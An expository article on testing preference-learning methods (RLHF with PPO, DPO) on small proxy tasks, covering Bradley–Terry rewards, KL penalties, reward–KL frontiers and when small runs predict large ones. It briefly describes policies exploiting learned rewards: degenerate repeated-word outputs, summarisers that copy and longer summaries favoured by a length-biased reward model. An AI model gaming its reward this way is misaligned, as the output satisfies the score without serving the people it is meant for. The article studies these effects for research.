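# Using small proxy tasks to develop and test preference-learning methods before scaling up

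## Preference learning and how its small test tasks arose

Preference learning trains a model from judgements about which of two outputs is better. It suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can specify. For example, a reader can usually pick the better of two summaries of the same article, even though nobody has a formula for a good summary. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output and is adjusted to produce outputs that earn more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as using human feedback in place of a reward function that an engineer would otherwise have to write.

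Most people have encountered the results of preference learning in chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists three kinds of training that now follow a language model's pretraining: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. Preference training mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

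Preference learning at full scale is expensive. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that reinforcement learning for a 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days, and that the labels took thousands of hours of human work. Few groups have the resources to do this for every idea. Researchers therefore usually try a new method on a small proxy task first, often with a small model or with software that supplies the judgements, and save large runs for promising ideas.

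### From comparisons to a reward

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. People are bad at giving marks out of ten, although these would carry more information in principle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people compared outputs much more consistently than they scored them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that good labellers used the scale differently from one another and that scores drifted as the model changed during training.

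Training still needs a number, and the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gets one out of comparisons. It assumes that each output has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a judge choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A has reward 1.5 and B has reward 0.5. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will choose A in about 73 comparisons out of 100. A gap of 3 would give about 95 out of 100, and equal rewards give an even split. Chess ratings predict results from rating gaps in much the same way. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to an additive constant.

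To build a reward model, experimenters train a neural network to score each output, adjusting its weights until the labels in the data become probable under the formula. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the judge's actual choice. In the example above, that is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. The plain formula implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between scores grows. Human labellers make mistakes even when the gap is large, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10 per cent chance that the labeller answers at random.

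### The objective, and two ways to pursue it

A reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those in its training data. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. If the policy maximizes the learned score without any constraint, it soon produces outputs that the reward model can't score reliably. Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a policy trained without the constraint on a task that rewarded cheerful story continuations. One sample contains the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

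The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and to charge the policy for moving away from it:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(π, ρ)

π is the policy, ρ is the reference model, and KL divergence measures how far apart their distributions are. It averages log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) over the policy's outputs, where x is the prompt and y the output. If the policy produces an output with reward 2 twenty times as often as the reference model does, the log ratio is log 20, or about 3. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3 and the net reward about 1.7.

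This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by e^(r/β), then divides by a constant, Z(x), so that the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. An extra unit of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, the formula is hard to use directly, and practical methods have to approach the solution some other way.

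RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains the policy by repeated sampling. The policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts β log(π/ρ) from each score. PPO then makes the outputs that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected score. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) contributed a clipping rule: once an update has changed the ratio of new to old probability by more than a set fraction, changing it further does not improve the objective. A run can therefore involve a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value function. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, the reward model and the value function the same size.

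Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and without the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/ρ) + β log Z(x). The troublesome Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a preference pair share a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between rewards, so Z(x) cancels. That leaves a loss that applies to the policy itself:

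loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred) / ρ(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / ρ(rejected)])

If β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred output and halved that of the rejected one, the term inside σ is 0.14 and the implied chance of the correct label is only 53 per cent, so training continues to widen the gap between the two outputs. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, much like ordinary supervised learning. In theory, DPO and PPO pursue the same objective, but it takes experiments to show whether they produce equally good policies. Rafailov and colleagues ran their experiments on film-review sentiment, Reddit summaries and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

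### Task, model and judge

The target setting is the model, task and judges that an experimenter wants to draw a conclusion about. The experimenter can simplify each one independently. The task might be finishing a film review on a happy note instead of open-ended assistance. The model might have a hundred million or so parameters instead of many billions, which makes it a proxy model. A simulated judge, which is a program or another model, can supply the labels instead of paid people.

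A proxy model saves computing time, and a simulated judge saves the wages of human judges and the time spent waiting for their answers. A simple task can provide a true reward, which neither of these does. A true reward is the quantity the experimenter wants to increase, in a form that a computer can calculate exactly. Without one, an experimenter who sees the learned reward rise has to go back to human judges to find out whether anything improved.

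Simplifying the judge, the task and the model also carries different risks, so it helps to keep the three separate. A perfectly consistent simulated judge doesn't make the errors a tired human labeller would. An easy task may have no loophole worth finding, and a small model may be too weak to find one that exists. Papers often reduce all three at once, so if a result later fails to carry over, nobody can tell which reduction caused the failure.

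Researchers have tested preference-learning methods on small tasks since the start of the modern field, and the practice remains common. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new algorithm with PPO on Reddit summaries and dialogue, using reward models built on Pythia-1B and GPT-2-large, which have about a billion parameters or fewer.

### Games with the score blacked out

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train reinforcement-learning agents on goals that only a person could judge. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to score, so the team showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked them to choose between them. They fit a reward model to these choices and trained the agent on that model, collecting more comparisons as the agent changed.

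To test whether this worked, they chose tasks that already had a score and hid the score from the agent. They used eight simulated control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and seven Atari games, where they covered the part of the screen that displays the score. In the standard versions of some robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls. The agent could learn from that alone that falling is bad, so they replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about like the rest of the score.

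The hidden score allowed a direct comparison of agents trained on the true reward, on human labels, and on synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the control tasks the team used 700 human labels, against 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic ones. With 700 labels the method nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 it did slightly better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward came earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, but they were clearly better on a walking robot called Ant, apparently because the labellers had instructions to favour a robot that stood upright.

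The Atari games were harder. The team collected 5,500 human labels per game. On most games, training with these labels worked as well as training with the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as training with 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

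I would not lean on the exact ratios.

Each human curve comes from a single run, while the others average five runs on the control tasks and three on Atari. One of the researchers also supplied the labels for two of the control tasks. Even so, synthetic labels resembled human ones closely enough to replace them where human labelling would have cost too much. The team therefore used synthetic labels for all its ablations, which are experiments that remove one component to measure its effect. In one ablation, the labels came only from the beginning of training. On Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. The team concluded that labelling has to continue while the agent learns.

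A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined preferences with recorded human play on nine Atari games, using up to 6,800 labels per run, most of them synthetic. They chose Atari because the games have a true reward, which allows objective evaluation, and they simulated preferences to make experiments faster. Fast experiments also helped them simplify the method. The 2017 system had picked clips on which several reward models disagreed, but they went back to picking clips at random after finding that selection by disagreement brought no improvement and slowed training down.

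### From mock sentiment to copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to pretrained language models, and they also began without human judges. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its estimate of how positive a text was (strictly, the log odds) as the true reward. The policy, a 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, was given a passage of 32 to 64 tokens (word pieces) from a book and generated 24 more. A simulated judge always chose the continuation that the classifier rated highest.

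With 20,000 to 60,000 such judgements, the policy performed nearly as well over five random seeds as one trained directly on the classifier. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could also estimate the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence, which would have been impossible with human judges. After 2 million sampled continuations, the policy's reward was still well below this maximum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

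The next experiment used human labellers instead of the classifier, and a larger model with 774 million parameters. Labellers saw four continuations and chose the most positive and happy one. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model produced text that evaluators preferred to the original model's in 88 per cent of cases, and to that of a model trained on the mock reward in 77 per cent. Increasing the number of labels to 20,000 brought no visible gain. The mock task had shown that the training method worked, but its classifier was a poor substitute for what people meant by happy. Its label count was also a poor guide to how many human labels the real task needed, although the two counts are only loosely comparable because they rest on different measures.

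Summarisation went worse. The model, trained with 60,000 labels, mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Evaluators still preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries 96 per cent of the time on Reddit and 84 per cent on news, but they liked a simple program that copies the first three sentences even better.

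Copying did keep most of the summaries truthful. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each for the original model. But they had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and had said nothing about copying, and they suspected that some labellers checked for copied text because it was quick. A researcher and a labeller picked the same summary out of four less than half the time, while two researchers agreed in about 60 per cent of cases. The mock task could not have exposed this problem, because its judge's verdict was the true reward by construction.

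The best labelling schedule also differed between the sentiment task and summarization. On the sentiment task, evaluators split evenly between the model trained on labels collected beforehand and the one trained on labels collected throughout training. On summaries, they preferred the continuously labelled model in about 65 per cent of cases on both datasets. Ziegler and colleagues cautioned that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human labels is expensive, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. Still, it is odd that continuous labelling had shown an advantage two years earlier on Pong, a game with no language in it, but showed none on the sentiment task, which used the same kind of model and the same algorithm as summarization.

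Stiennon and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, then enlarged the summarisation experiment. They trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on about 65,000 comparisons, and replaced continuous labelling with large batches, which made quality easier to control. They trained and supervised the labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time when choosing between two summaries. They also checked that the models were not just copying. Evaluators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times its size that had learned only from examples.

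The basic recipe of a reward model, a KL penalty and PPO thus carried over from the mock task to a model about fifty times larger. The label count and the labelling schedule did not carry over, and neither did the assumption that the judge's verdict could be accepted without checking. Stiennon and colleagues changed the model size, the labelling procedure and parts of the algorithm at once, so it is unclear what stopped the copying. Anyone who designs a small preference-learning experiment, or reads a paper that relies on one, faces the same question of which conclusions will still hold when the task, the model and the judging are scaled up.

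## What a small experiment is for and when it saves money

One large training run can cost as much as thousands of small ones. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with its variants and competitors in about 240 runs on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using about 235 H100 GPU-hours in total. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a single reinforcement-learning run of 100,000 GPU-hours, about 400 times as many as all of Li's runs combined. With small runs, an experimenter can try many methods and remove their components one by one.

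The saving from using a smaller model depends on whether the amount of data shrinks too. In pretraining, larger models usually get proportionally more data, so computation grows with the square of model size. On that basis, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run with 1 billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million, or 1,024 runs with 34 million. In preference learning, the set of preference pairs often stays the same whatever the model's size, so a model an eighth as large cuts the cost about eightfold instead of 64-fold.

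Some of the money saved should go towards repeating each experiment with different random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data, and two seeds can give noticeably different scores. Li trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, with five seeds each. Few groups could repeat a 100,000-hour run five times to rule out luck.

Small runs also make mistakes cheap to fix. Li found that changing the seed had no effect in part of the experiment because the seed was never passed to the code that orders the data. Repeating the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters took only 15 runs, and the rankings held. The repeats also showed how much variation the bug had hidden. At 3 billion parameters, DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between seeds.

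A simple task can also have a true reward and a judge that makes no mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters using the same error-free preferences in the same order. Because the labels were so clean, the experimenters could distinguish between four formulas for how performance grows with the amount of preference data. Human judges would have made the comparison less clear, and the paper leaves tests with human preferences to future work.

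Small experiments also let researchers with less money take part. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimated in *Revisiting Rainbow* that one research GPU of the time cost about US$6,000, or roughly 20 months of the average minimum wage in South America. They also complained that major conferences rarely accepted a new reinforcement-learning method without results on the standard, expensive benchmarks. Li, too, lacked the hardware to fully fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model.

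### Five claims and the evidence they need

How much evidence a small run must provide depends on what the researcher wants to claim from it. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) borrows four questions from the social sciences: whether the estimate is reliable given the number of runs, whether the change caused the difference, whether the result applies to the model of interest, and whether the experiment measures what the researcher means to study. The claims below are ordered from those that need the least evidence to those that need the most.

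A couple of runs on an easy task are often enough to check that the code works. The policy should approach a reward known to be reachable, a very large β should keep it close to the reference model, and a new seed should change the result. Failure on such a task is informative, although these runs test only the code they use. A run on one GPU, for example, can't reveal a fault in how several GPUs exchange data.

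A small experiment can show that an effect is possible if it demonstrates the effect clearly, includes a control, and is repeated with a few seeds. The endless Pong rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw were enough to show, without a larger agent, that early labels alone can mislead an agent. Showing that an effect can't occur is much harder. König and colleagues point out that some behaviours emerge only above a certain model size, so experimenters can't study them with smaller models.

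To show that one method beats another, an experiment must give both the same starting model, data and evaluation, and comparable tuning effort. The gap must also exceed what luck could produce, and the more methods an experimenter tries, the more likely it is that one looks good by luck. Li's best DPO variant scored 4.1 percentage points above plain DPO on school mathematics problems, but the lead was not significant after a correction for 19 comparisons. Even a sound comparison establishes the order only for the model tested. Rankings can reverse as models grow, so a claim about larger models needs comparisons at more than one size. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) tests four models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, with four to five seeds in the main experiments, and sensibly notes that transfer to larger models remains to be verified.

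To claim that **the gain has a certain size**, an experimenter needs more than a ranking of the methods. The claim also requires a margin of error, results at several model sizes to show how the gain changes, and a larger model held back to test the forecast. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and data, to separate samples of runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because small sampling errors grew with distance. Forecasts about ten times beyond the fitted range were reasonably accurate in their pretraining experiments, but they warn against just extending the curves and picking the method with the lowest one.

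Suppose β = 0.1 works best on a small model and the experimenter wants to use it on a large one. Method A may beat method B over a wide range of settings, but the best setting is a single point and may change with model size. Evidence that small runs can predict the best setting has to include a search at two or more sizes, a best value that stays the same or changes by a regular rule, and a check close to the target size. König and colleagues note that the best learning rate usually falls as models grow, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) cites evidence that settings tuned on small models often transfer poorly.

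### How often small runs have picked the right winner

Obando-Ceron and Castro asked whether much smaller games would have led to the same conclusions as a well-known 2018 study. In that study, Hessel and colleagues introduced Rainbow, an agent that adds six improvements to DQN, an earlier algorithm for playing Atari games. Five runs on each of 57 games, at about five days a run, take roughly 34,200 GPU-hours before any tuning.

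"Revisiting Rainbow" tested each improvement to DQN by adding it alone to DQN and by removing it alone from Rainbow, which combines them all. The tests included four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Training on the slowest of these took under two hours on an ordinary processor, so it was practical to average 100 runs for each result. The tests also included five miniature Atari games, with 10 runs each.

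The main conclusion held, because the full combination again made the best agent overall. The results differed from Atari for distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent predicts the whole range of rewards it might collect instead of only the average. Adding this component to DQN hurt performance on some small games, and removing it from Rainbow helped on others. A researcher with only the small games would therefore have chosen the right combination but misjudged the value of distributional learning.

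Two later studies measured agreement between small and large language models for choosing pretraining data, which is a different problem from choosing a preference-learning method. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (*Small-to-Large Generalization*, 2025) trained models on ten different data sources or selections. They checked whether the data that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, which took 175 times as much computation. The small model's losses accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the large model's losses on two of the six test sets, and for 65 per cent on the worst, the reading-comprehension test SQuAD. With a still smaller model, which took 1/370 of the large model's computation, the match became poor on two test sets.

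Some small models were better guides than others, despite the high correlation. When Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to choose training data for the large one, the chosen data beat a random selection at every size they tried. But the benefit began to shrink once training the small model took only a quarter of the large model's computation.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results from 150-million-parameter models picked the better collection in about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Eight methods of fitting scaling laws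 to several model sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computation.

The 80 per cent is an average over very different tasks. Small runs predicted the winner on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were better than trivial only when the models used almost as much computation as the target. Small models predicted best when scores differed widely between collections or varied little between seeds. The scoring method also mattered. Two programming benchmarks were useless at small sizes when Magnusson and colleagues counted correct answers, but agreement reached about 80 per cent when they used the probability the small model gave to the correct answer.

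Building the whole set of models took about 820,000 GPU-hours. Few groups could afford to measure ranking agreement this thoroughly for preference learning, so anyone who screens methods on small models has to make a rough guess at that agreement.

### What screening ten candidates gains

A simple calculation shows what a given level of agreement is worth. Suppose that each candidate method has one score in the proxy setting and another in the target setting, and that across candidates the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution. This means that each score follows a bell curve and that one number, the correlation ρ, describes the link between them. If p is the share of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly, then

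p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which gives ρ = sin(π(p − 0.5))

When p = 0.8, ρ is sin(0.3π), or about 0.81. The worst case in Khaddaj and colleagues' comparison is almost the same, because explaining 65 per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of √0.65, also about 0.81.

Now take ten candidates and choose the one with the best proxy score. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. In the target setting the winner keeps only a fraction ρ of that lead, because some of its proxy score was luck or suited the small setting alone:

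expected gain = ρ × 1.54 = 0.81 × 1.54 ≈ 1.25 standard deviations

The gain is the improvement over picking a candidate at random, measured in units of the spread of the candidates' true performance in the target setting. Running all ten candidates at full size would gain 1.54. If ρ were only 0.3, which corresponds to about 60 per cent agreement, screening would gain 0.46.

The two approaches differ far more in computation than in gain. Based on the model sizes and token counts that Magnusson and colleagues list, a 150-million-parameter run takes about 1.9 per cent of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter run. Ten small runs and one full run of the winner therefore take about as much computation as 1.2 full runs, while the direct comparison takes ten full runs. The small runs achieve roughly 81 per cent of the gain with 12 per cent of the computation. Screening all 25 collections and training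 the winner would take about as much computation as 1.5 full runs and gain 1.59, slightly more than the gain from testing ten candidates at full size.

Screening saves money only when small runs are cheap enough. Suppose a proxy run costs half as much as a full run and agreement is still 80 per cent. Ten proxy runs plus the final run then cost as much as six full runs. Testing six randomly chosen candidates at full size would cost the same and gain 1.27, so the proxy saves nothing. At ρ = 0.3, proxy runs must be much cheaper to be worthwhile. Even if each costs only a tenth of a full run, screening costs as much as two full runs and gains 0.46, while testing two candidates at full size gains 0.56.

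Human labels can easily push a small run past that limit, because shrinking the model doesn't reduce the cost of labelling if every candidate needs its own fresh judgements from paid labellers. Tuning also adds to the cost of small runs. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings at each model size before their scaling law became accurate, and 256 runs at 34 million parameters cost a quarter as much as one run at 1 billion.

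Several assumptions make the proxy look better than it is. The formula treats the candidates as independent draws, although ten variants of DPO share most of their code. It also assumes that the link between the scores stays the same for extreme candidates, which include the winner. The largest assumption is the 80 per cent figure, which comes from work on pretraining data and a jump from 150 million parameters to 1 billion. The figure could be much lower for preference-learning methods, and if large models tend to reverse the small-model order, ρ is negative and screening does worse than picking at random.

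By contrast, one assumption favors full runs, because the 1.54 figure treats each run as a perfect measure of a candidate. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points between seeds even at 1 billion parameters. If the candidates hardly differ, as seems true of most of Li's DPO variants, a difference of 1.25 standard deviations may be too small to notice in either setting.

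### The case for testing at full size

Some researchers hold that an important decision needs a test on the model that people will use. König and colleagues give the best argument for this. More small runs can make an estimate more precise, and a controlled comparison can show that the change caused the difference, but only training a larger model can show whether the result extends to it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of building a 3-billion-parameter model, also warns that promising results from small ablations sometimes fail to carry over, although the project relied on such ablations throughout.

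Lourie and colleagues reply that much of the distrust comes from poor tuning. To test this, they revisited the question of where to put the normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a workable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle it. Using models of 4 to 134 million parameters, with at least 128 combinations of settings at each size, they reached the accepted answer for about the cost of a handful of 1-billion-parameter runs. The result is encouraging, but they knew the answer in advance, and one of their two ways of extending the curves wrongly predicted that the other design would do better at sizes beyond those they tested. They also limit their method to changes in the model with the pretraining data held fixed, and they judge success by pretraining loss. Preference learning aims at a reward, so their result doesn't settle whether small experiments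 can be trusted there.

The screening arithmetic suggests that testing everything at full size wastes money when there are dozens of candidates, they differ widely, and a full run costs fifty times as much as a small one. Under those conditions, picking the wrong candidate loses only some of the possible gain. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) similarly treats small runs as a forecast of the return on a large run before anyone commits the resources.

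With only two or three candidates, a small experiment has little to screen out, so a team that can afford the full run is usually better off going straight to it. Full-size tests are also necessary when the behaviour being studied may not exist in small models, or when a mistake would reach users and be hard to undo. Picking a slightly inferior variant of DPO loses a little quality, but a team that relies on a small run to conclude that its large model won't exploit the reward model could release a model that does.

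## Choosing a task with a known true reward

A small experiment is easier to interpret when a program can calculate the true reward, but a good test task needs more than that. It must also leave room for methods to improve and to fail, separate strong methods from weak ones, take little compute per run, and include the difficulty that the new method is meant to overcome.

### What the task has to provide

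The true reward has to be the goal itself, because a formula that tracks the goal when models are weak may stop tracking it as they improve. ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one, is easy to compute. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with their labellers about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from models that had learned only from examples. On summaries from models trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50 per cent, the level of chance. An experimenter who treated ROUGE as the true reward could no longer measure progress once the methods began to work. A sentiment classifier's score avoids this problem if the experimenter defines the score as the goal. The experiment then tests how well a method raises the score, whether or not people would like the resulting text.

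The reference model should score well below the maximum, so that good methods have room to improve on it. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trained a text generator to finish film reviews with a requested sentiment, and the success rate rose from 60 to 99 per cent, so a better algorithm could gain less than one more percentage point. Bad methods should also score poorly on the task. Stiennon and colleagues decided against training on news articles because copying the opening sentences works very well there. Copying works poorly on Reddit posts, so a model has to learn to summarise.

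Some tasks leave room for improvement but still don't show which method is better. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for writing outputs close to 203 tokens long, the average length in their dataset. All the algorithms they tried performed about equally well. When they rewarded the shortest possible output instead, DPO clearly beat supervised training on only the preferred outputs. A quick precaution is to run two familiar methods that ought to differ before testing a new one. If they perform equally well, the task probably won't show how the new method compares either.

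The slowest method in a comparison limits how quickly experiments on a task can be run. On the shortest-output task, a version of DPO that trained on fresh outputs from the policy converged in 0.4 hours on one A40 GPU. PPO took 4.8 hours, and reward-weighted regression, which imitates the policy's own outputs in proportion to their exponentiated reward, took 15.5 hours. An experimenter who plans compute time around the fastest method may have to give the slower ones fewer seeds or less tuning.

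The last requirement is easy to neglect because a task can meet all the others without it. If a method is meant to handle contradictory labels, a task with perfect labels can't test whether it does. If a method is meant to find good outputs that the reference model rarely produces, the reference model must rarely produce good outputs on the task.

### The IMDb task, step by step

In the best-known task of this kind, a model writes a positive ending to a film review. The reviews come from a public dataset of 50,000 IMDb reviews labeled positive or negative. Rafailov and colleagues used this task for their first test of DPO.

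1. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on IMDb reviews. The result served as the reference model and as the starting point for training.
2. They cut reviews down to their first 2 to 8 tokens and sampled four completions for each of 25,000 such prefixes.
3. A sentiment classifier based on the language model RoBERTa gave each completion a probability of being positive. This probability was the true reward.
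4. Within each pair of completions, the one with the higher probability became the preferred output. Four completions form six pairs, so the 25,000 prefixes yielded 150,000 preference pairs.
5. They trained policies with DPO, PPO and simpler methods. For PPO they first trained a reward model on the pairs, but they also ran a version of PPO that received the classifier's score directly.
6. They repeated the training with different settings, 22 runs in all. DPO's β ranged from 0.05 to 5, and PPO's target KL from 3 to 12.
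7. After every 100 training steps, they measured the policy's average true reward on test prompts and its KL divergence from the reference model.

The classifier produced more than twice as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues collected from people. Rafailov and colleagues used a larger policy and classifier than is usual for this task, because the default policy wrote poor text and the default classifier gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. Anyone repeating the experiment should take care over the initial fine-tuning, because every KL measurement depends on the model it produces. The main text describes fine-tuning until convergence, but the appendix gives one epoch on a subset of the data.

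DPO earned the highest reward at every KL divergence, beating even the version of PPO that used the classifier's own score. This last comparison is more informative because that version had no reward-model errors. PPO and DPO optimise the same objective in theory, so PPO's shortfall must have come from its optimisation or tuning. Without a true reward, nobody could have ruled out a bad reward model as the cause.

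### Why a frontier is fairer than single points

A target KL of 6 in PPO and a β of 0.1 in DPO both limit how far the policy moves, but not necessarily by the same amount. If we compare one run of each, the method with the looser limit will often get more reward for that reason alone. Rafailov and colleagues therefore plotted reward against KL for all the runs and compared methods at the same KL. The highest reward reached at each KL forms the upper edge of such a plot, called the reward–KL frontier.

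A problem with two outcomes shows what an ideal frontier looks like. Suppose the reference model writes a good completion half the time and a bad one half the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy under the KL penalty then writes the good completion with probability

p = e^(1/β) / (e^(1/β) + 1)

This is also the policy's expected reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is

KL = p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p))

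With natural logarithms, the unit of KL is the nat.

| β | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.603 |

Each policy is the best possible one for its own β. Someone who looked only at reward would call the third the best method, although all three came from the same formula. Reward also rises more slowly as KL increases. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.150 to the reward and 0.217 nats to the KL, while lowering it again to 0.25 adds only 0.101 to the reward and 0.275 nats to the KL. A perfect reward of 1 would need a KL of log 2, or 0.693 nats.

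A flawed method ends up below the curve. Suppose the good completion has two wordings, and the reference model writes each a quarter of the time. The best policy makes both wordings equally more likely, so the figures in the table still hold. A policy that also earns 0.881 but always uses the same wording has a KL of 0.938, which is nearly three times as high as necessary and higher than a perfect reward would require. Its position on the plot is a sign that it has lost half of the good answers, which can't be seen from its reward alone.

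Methods with rewards near the top of the scale are especially hard to rank without a frontier of reward against KL divergence. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) controls a model's preferences through its internal states and tests several versions of the method on 2,048 IMDb prompts. At one control strength, four versions earned rewards of 0.916, 0.941, 0.945 and 0.963, with KL divergences of 0.024, 0.028, 0.033 and 0.043 respectively. Versions with higher rewards also moved further from the reference model, so no version beat another on both measures. The paper sensibly draws no conclusion about which would earn the highest reward at the same KL.

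Those divergences are averages per token, whereas Rafailov and colleagues summed the divergence over the whole completion. A KL of 0.03 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over 100 tokens, so the two papers' plots can't share an axis. A fair comparison of frontiers also requires about the same number of runs for each method.

### Reddit summaries as the intermediate task

The TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset pairs Reddit posts with summaries by the people who posted them. It is a natural next step after IMDb. The outputs are still short and the human preference labels are public, but no program can calculate how good a summary is.

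Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169. They kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, to reduce the influence of length on quality. The goal was to write the best summary in fewer than 48 tokens, which the researchers judged by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who hadn't read it. Even they agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons, so experiments on this task can't have labels as clean as those in the IMDb task.

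The trained models learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred these to the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65 per cent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The reward model was also biased towards length. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76 per cent of the time, but the largest policy's reward model did so only 63 per cent of the time. A task in which every completion has the same length can't reveal this bias.

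Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) chose TL;DR for *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, their attempt to reproduce OpenAI's results with open code, because summaries are easier to evaluate than general instruction-following and short texts train faster. A judge of instruction-following might have to assess 800 lines of generated code, whereas a bad summary usually leaves something out, gets something wrong or makes something up. Faster training let the team repeat experiments and fix problems. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds and a single learning rate, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the summaries. Larger models beat the human-written summaries more often, as Stiennon and colleagues had also found.

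The reproduction also uncovered a fault that fixed-length outputs would have hidden. Programmers often pad the shorter texts in a batch with the same marker that ends a text. Training code ignores padding, so it also ignores the genuine end markers, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate marker for padding, and their final models always learned to end their summaries.

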